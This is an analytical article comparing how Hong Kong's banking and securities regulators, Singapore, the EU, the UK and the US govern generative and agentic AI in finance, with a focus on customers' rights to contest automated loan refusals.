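The industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but smaller banks could struggle with model governance, according to *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026). This is plausible because a small bank has to test and monitor an agent much as a large one does, but with fewer specialists and less influence over the vendor. Large banks are also short of specialists. The Standard reports that Chris Yip, who runs financial crime compliance at Bank of China (Hong Kong), said agents save time and resources but make it more important to find people who understand how the models work.

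A more critical response came from Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, who asked the HKMA on 16 November 2026 to ensure that customers can contest what an agent does. Under Thornhill's test, a customer should be able to identify an important reason for the action, have a practical way to investigate it, and get a reasoned reply from someone with the power to act on the findings.

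Thornhill illustrates this with a fictional applicant who earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a retainer, and applies for a loan that requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. In one version, the agent mistakes the retainer for transfers between her own accounts and refuses the loan. Because the refusal notice names the category of income it excluded, she can explain what the payments are. A human reviewer reads the contract and bank statements and withdraws the ground for refusal, without needing to know how the model works.

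In the other version, the agent makes no mistake. The bank's rule excludes retainers that the client can end on less than 90 days' notice, and the applicant's requires only 30. She asks why the notice period should exclude the whole payment. The reviewer can confirm the calculation but can't justify the rule, so he has to ask the person responsible for the policy.

The second version shows a limit of human review that has little to do with AI. Even a competent reviewer can leave the customer's objection unanswered if they can only check that the agent followed the rule. Thornhill suggests recording separately whether the bank has answered the objection, whether the original reason still stands and what the final decision is. This seems useful for loan refusals but probably excessive for small complaints. Contestability reports no trial of the method with banks or customers and no measured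 cost.

### Is the circular still in force?

The circular is probably still in force, but its status since the ART framework came out is not settled. The HKMA's online repository listed it as "Current" in April 2026, six months before the framework, so the listing cannot show whether the framework replaced or amended it. 卢's report of the launch mentions no withdrawal of earlier guidance, but this is only weak evidence that the circular survived, since a short news story could omit that. The discussion paper does not change the circular.

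A bank should keep following the circular unless the HKMA tells it otherwise. Compliance staff can check for changes in the version history and superseded documents fields of the repository entry, or ask their supervisor. The circular and the framework may both apply. They are consistent on accountability and the need for human oversight, but it is less clear whether a bank whose "early stage" has ended under the circular must still provide human oversight under the framework. Yuen's remarks suggest that it must, but leave open how much.

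## How does the circular compare with other regulators' rules?

Of the regulators compared here, only the HKMA offers customers an opt-out specifically from generative AI, but the opt-out is temporary and comes in guidance rather than law. Customers who are refused credit can demand more in the European Union and the United Kingdom, where the law lets them contest an automated decision. In the United States, a lender must give its actual reasons for the refusal.

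| Duty | HKMA (banks) | SFC (brokers) | Singapore | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance | Guidance on existing duties | Guidance, phased in from October 2027 | Law | Law and binding conduct rules |
| Human review | Early in deployment | For high-risk uses | In proportion to risk | Oversight of high-risk uses from December 2027 | On request after an automated decision |
| Refusing or contesting | Early opt-out where practicable, or a review | No opt-out | Voluntary review channel | Right to contest an automated decision | Right to contest an automated decision |
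| Disclosure of AI | Always | At each interaction, for high-risk uses | In proportion to risk | Unless obvious | For automated decisions, and where customers need it |
| Explanation | On request | No separate right | On request, voluntary | Right, for automated decisions | Information about an automated decision |
| Fairness | No unfair bias | Suitable advice | In proportion to risk | Bias checks on data for high-risk uses | Good outcomes, equality law |

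An "automated decision" here is one with a significant effect on a person that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement.

### Legal force and timing

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses Hong Kong's brokers and fund managers, also chose guidance. It issued a circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024, 12 weeks after the HKMA's. The circular took effect immediately and explains how firms should meet their existing regulatory duties, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). It covers both a firm's own products and those it buys from others (A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*). The SFC promised a "pragmatic approach" to assessing compliance (Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI language models*).

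The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the city-state's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026, more than two years after the circular. It had consulted on them from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). MAS first proposed a 12-month transition (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025). It kept that deadline for oversight and risk management systems, which institutions need by October 2027, but gave them until October 2028 for staff capability and for controls over the AI life cycle (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

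The extra year matters to customers because the draft's life cycle controls included explainability, fairness and human oversight. As with the HKMA's circulars, a bank that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can consider the departure when it assesses the bank.

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It came into force on 1 August 2024, less than three weeks before the HKMA's circular, but its duties start in stages. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring of individuals, were due to start then too, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A company that breaches either set of duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's data protection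 law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and already covers many automated credit decisions.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan AI-specific rules. It relies mainly on its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA can fine firms that breach the Duty, but customers cannot sue them for it. In January 2026 the FCA opened a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, and Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. New data protection rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, are a more important change for borrowers who are refused loans.

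### Human review

The HKMA's human-in-the-loop requirement depends on how long the model has been in use, whereas the SFC's depends on what the model is used for. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) notes that the SFC treats investment recommendations, investment advice and investment research for clients as high-risk. According to Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI*, a person should review all of the model's output for these uses before anyone acts on it. Clifford Chance sees some flexibility in how firms do this, but the requirement does not lapse as a firm gains experience.

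The SFC also expects firms to test whether the output stays consistent when a user words the same request differently (Stephenson Harwood's *2024 end of year update on fintech related laws and regulations*). This test is useful for investment advice because a chatbot might recommend a bond fund to a client who asks for something "safe" and a share fund to a client in the same circumstances who asks for something "not too risky".

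A firm planning a high-risk use has to comply with the SFC's notification rules, and the SFC encourages it to discuss the plan early, according to MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI*. The HKMA's circular has no equivalent.

Many Hong Kong banks also sell investments, but the SFC addressed its circular to the corporations it licenses. A bank that sells funds itself does so as a "registered institution" under the HKMA's day-to-day supervision, so the SFC's circular does not directly apply to it. If the bank has a separate brokerage company with an SFC licence, that company must follow the SFC's circular. One banking group could therefore have two robo-advisers giving the same advice, with a permanent human check on the broker's and a human check only at an early stage on the bank's.

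The bank would be unwise to take advantage of the gap. The SFC's code of conduct requires both banks and brokers to recommend only investments that suit the client, and a model's bad recommendation is equally unsuitable from either. The simplest policy is to apply the SFC's standard to investment advice throughout the group. The bank also needs to control its general chatbot, since a customer who asks about deposit rates may go on to ask whether to move the money into a fund. At that point the chatbot should refer her to an employee or decline to answer.

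SFC chief executive Julia Leung said in September 2026 that the regulator was considering further guidance to help firms apply the existing principles to agentic AI, according to METROHK. MAS plans to consult on the same subject in 2027, Tan reports.

In Singapore, weak human oversight was among the concerns behind the MAS consultation (Bird & Bird's *Singapore*), and the draft scaled oversight to risk (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*). The EU's high-risk rules are more detailed. A developer must design a credit-scoring system so that people can oversee it, and the bank must assign that oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the AI Act does not require an employee to approve every refusal, so the HKMA's early-stage clause, read strictly, goes further on that point.

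### Refusing or contesting a decision

The GDPR has elements of both an opt-out and a right to contest. It bars a company from making a significant automated decision about a person unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When a bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the customer obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights do not expire after an "early stage".

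The GDPR's rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

The UK relaxed its version of the rule in February 2026. A bank can now automate significant decisions on most legal grounds, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must still tell the customer about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks and let her contest the outcome. She has less chance of avoiding an automated decision than she would under EU law, but similar remedies afterwards.

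Singapore's guidelines do not appear to give customers anything like an opt-out. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists their key expectations as clear accountability, managing risk across the AI life cycle, managing outside suppliers and acting in proportion to risk, all of which concern how an institution runs itself. The closest thing to a customer's right is in MAS's voluntary 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), under which institutions should give people a way to appeal against AI-driven decisions and request a review.

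### Disclosure and explanation

The HKMA's disclosure duty is broader than the EU's. Under the AI Act, developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The HKMA's duty also covers the model's purpose and limitations, which the Act's general duty for chatbots does not.

The SFC is stricter about when to disclose. Stephenson Harwood point out that for high-risk uses, it expects a notice every time a client interacts with the model, not just once upfront. The HKMA's circular doesn't cover this, so a bank could arguably comply by putting a notice in its account-opening terms, though few customers would remember it when a chatbot quotes them a fee two years later.

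The UK has no general duty to disclose the use of a chatbot. But the Consumer Duty requires firms to give customers the information they need to make effective decisions, which will often include the fact that an answer came from a machine. Singapore introduced separate guidelines in July 2026 on personal data in generative AI and how users are told about its use (Thirunagaran, 2026, *Singapore introduces generative AI guidelines on use of personal data, chatbots*).

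Explaining a decision is harder than providing a notice. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a person asks about an automated credit assessment, the company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. A bank using a language model could show this by rerunning the application with one fact changed, though it would have to repeat the test several times if the model's answers vary.

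### Fairness

Every regime here rules out some kinds of unfair treatment, but they expect banks to respond differently. The HKMA suggests anonymising data, which can make bias harder to find. The AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, and under strict conditions it lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct it.

The FCA requires firms to monitor whether any group of customers is getting worse outcomes than others, and equality law separately prohibits discrimination. Monitoring outcomes suits generative AI quite well, since a bank can compare refusal rates or wrong answers across groups without understanding how the model works. The bank still needs to know which group each customer belongs to, or have a reasonable way of estimating it.

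### The same refusal under each set of rules

Suppose a customer applies for a personal loan of HK$100,000 (about US$13,000). A generative AI system analyzes six months of her bank statements, finds two months without a salary and wrongly infers that she has lost her job. She had taken unpaid leave and is now back at work. The system refuses the loan without any employee looking at the application.

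**Hong Kong.** The bank should have told her in advance that generative AI would assess her application and explained its limitations. If the bank is at an early stage of using the technology, it should also have let her opt out as far as practicable. After the refusal, she can request human intervention or a review, and an explanation of the data and factors the bank used. But the circular sets no deadline for a reply. The bank also need not volunteer its reasons, so if she doesn't ask, she may never learn that the system misread her leave.

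The SFC's circular would not cover this loan. It could cover a broker that uses a language model to decide on loans for buying shares, because such lending is a regulated activity. The SFC does not name credit as a high-risk use, though Linklaters describes its list as non-exhaustive.

**Singapore.** Under the voluntary FEAT principles, the customer can ask what data the bank used and how it affected the decision. She can also appeal, and the bank should consider verified new information, such as a letter from her employer. The 2026 guidelines should make the bank test its system better, but they do not appear to add to what she can demand.

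**European Union.** A consumer who is refused a loan is in a much stronger position in the EU, partly because of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which is not specifically about AI. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. The lender must promptly tell her about the refusal and, where relevant, that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. She can demand a clear explanation, express her view and have the decision reviewed. These rights apply even if only part of the assessment was automated, so she would keep them if an employee signed off on the result. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000, for which she would depend on the GDPR and other credit law.

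From December 2027, the AI Act will also require the bank to tell the customer that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her, and will give her a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These protections will help most with loans that the directive doesn't cover.

In the United Kingdom, the bank must tell the customer about the automated decision, let her respond, have a person intervene if she asks, and let her contest the result. If it refused her because of information from a credit reference agency, it must say so and name the agency. She could also complain that the bank had failed to support her properly, as the Consumer Duty requires.

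**United States.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require the lender to tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can request them. It cannot merely say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. A reason such as "length of employment" would alert her to the mistake. But these rules don't give her a right to a human reviewer or to know that the lender used AI.

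The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in guidance published in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the statute and the regulation still impose the duty.

Under the American rule, a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit must describe the factors it actually considered, so an explanation generated by the AI model is not enough. A lender cannot lawfully use the model to refuse applicants if it cannot establish the true reasons.

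### Principles or binding rules?

The main argument for principles is that they can keep up with the technology. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for about 150 financial firms in Asia, warned MAS that prescriptive rules may quickly become obsolete as language models and agents develop. It cited Hong Kong as a good example of judging AI uses by their overall risk instead of by fixed categories. ASIFMA is not neutral, since its members would bear the cost of stricter rules, but some of its practical objections are good. For instance, it asked whether a bank would have to list every agent separately in an inventory when several run on the same system. It also opposed a mandatory new committee for AI risk, arguing that most institutions already have suitable committees. The HKMA avoided that dispute by asking only for "an appropriate committee".

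The EU's experience supports the argument. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They later postponed the rules for high-risk systems before they took effect. The HKMA surveyed banks in May 2024 and issued its circular in August.

But flexible wording, such as the HKMA's undefined "early stage", leaves each bank to decide what it means, so two banks with identical chatbots can reach different answers. Principles can also be slow to introduce and burdensome to follow. Nearly three years will pass between the start of MAS's consultation and the date when the last of its guidelines apply. Conventus Law called the MAS draft less prescriptive than the AI Act but still expected institutions to need major compliance work.

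People who prefer binding rules can cite the refused loan as an example. In the EU, the customer has a right she can take to a regulator or a court, and the bank knows before launch that it must be able to provide a human assessment. In Hong Kong, she depends on the bank following its supervisor's guidance.

A counterargument is that binding rules are less certain than they look. The GDPR had applied for more than five years before the EU's Court of Justice settled whether a credit score could count as an automated decision. A binding rule also does not help customers while lawmakers keep postponing it.

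This reply works better against detailed rules on building and managing AI than against binding rules in general. The American duty to give reasons dates from the 1970s and mentions no technology, but it still applies when a lender uses a language model, because it specifies what the customer must receive and leaves the method to the lender. Principles are probably better for matters such as testing and committee structure, where good practice is still changing. A customer who is refused credit needs the true reasons and a person who can correct a mistake. Those needs are simple and unlikely to change, so there is little reason to leave them to guidance.
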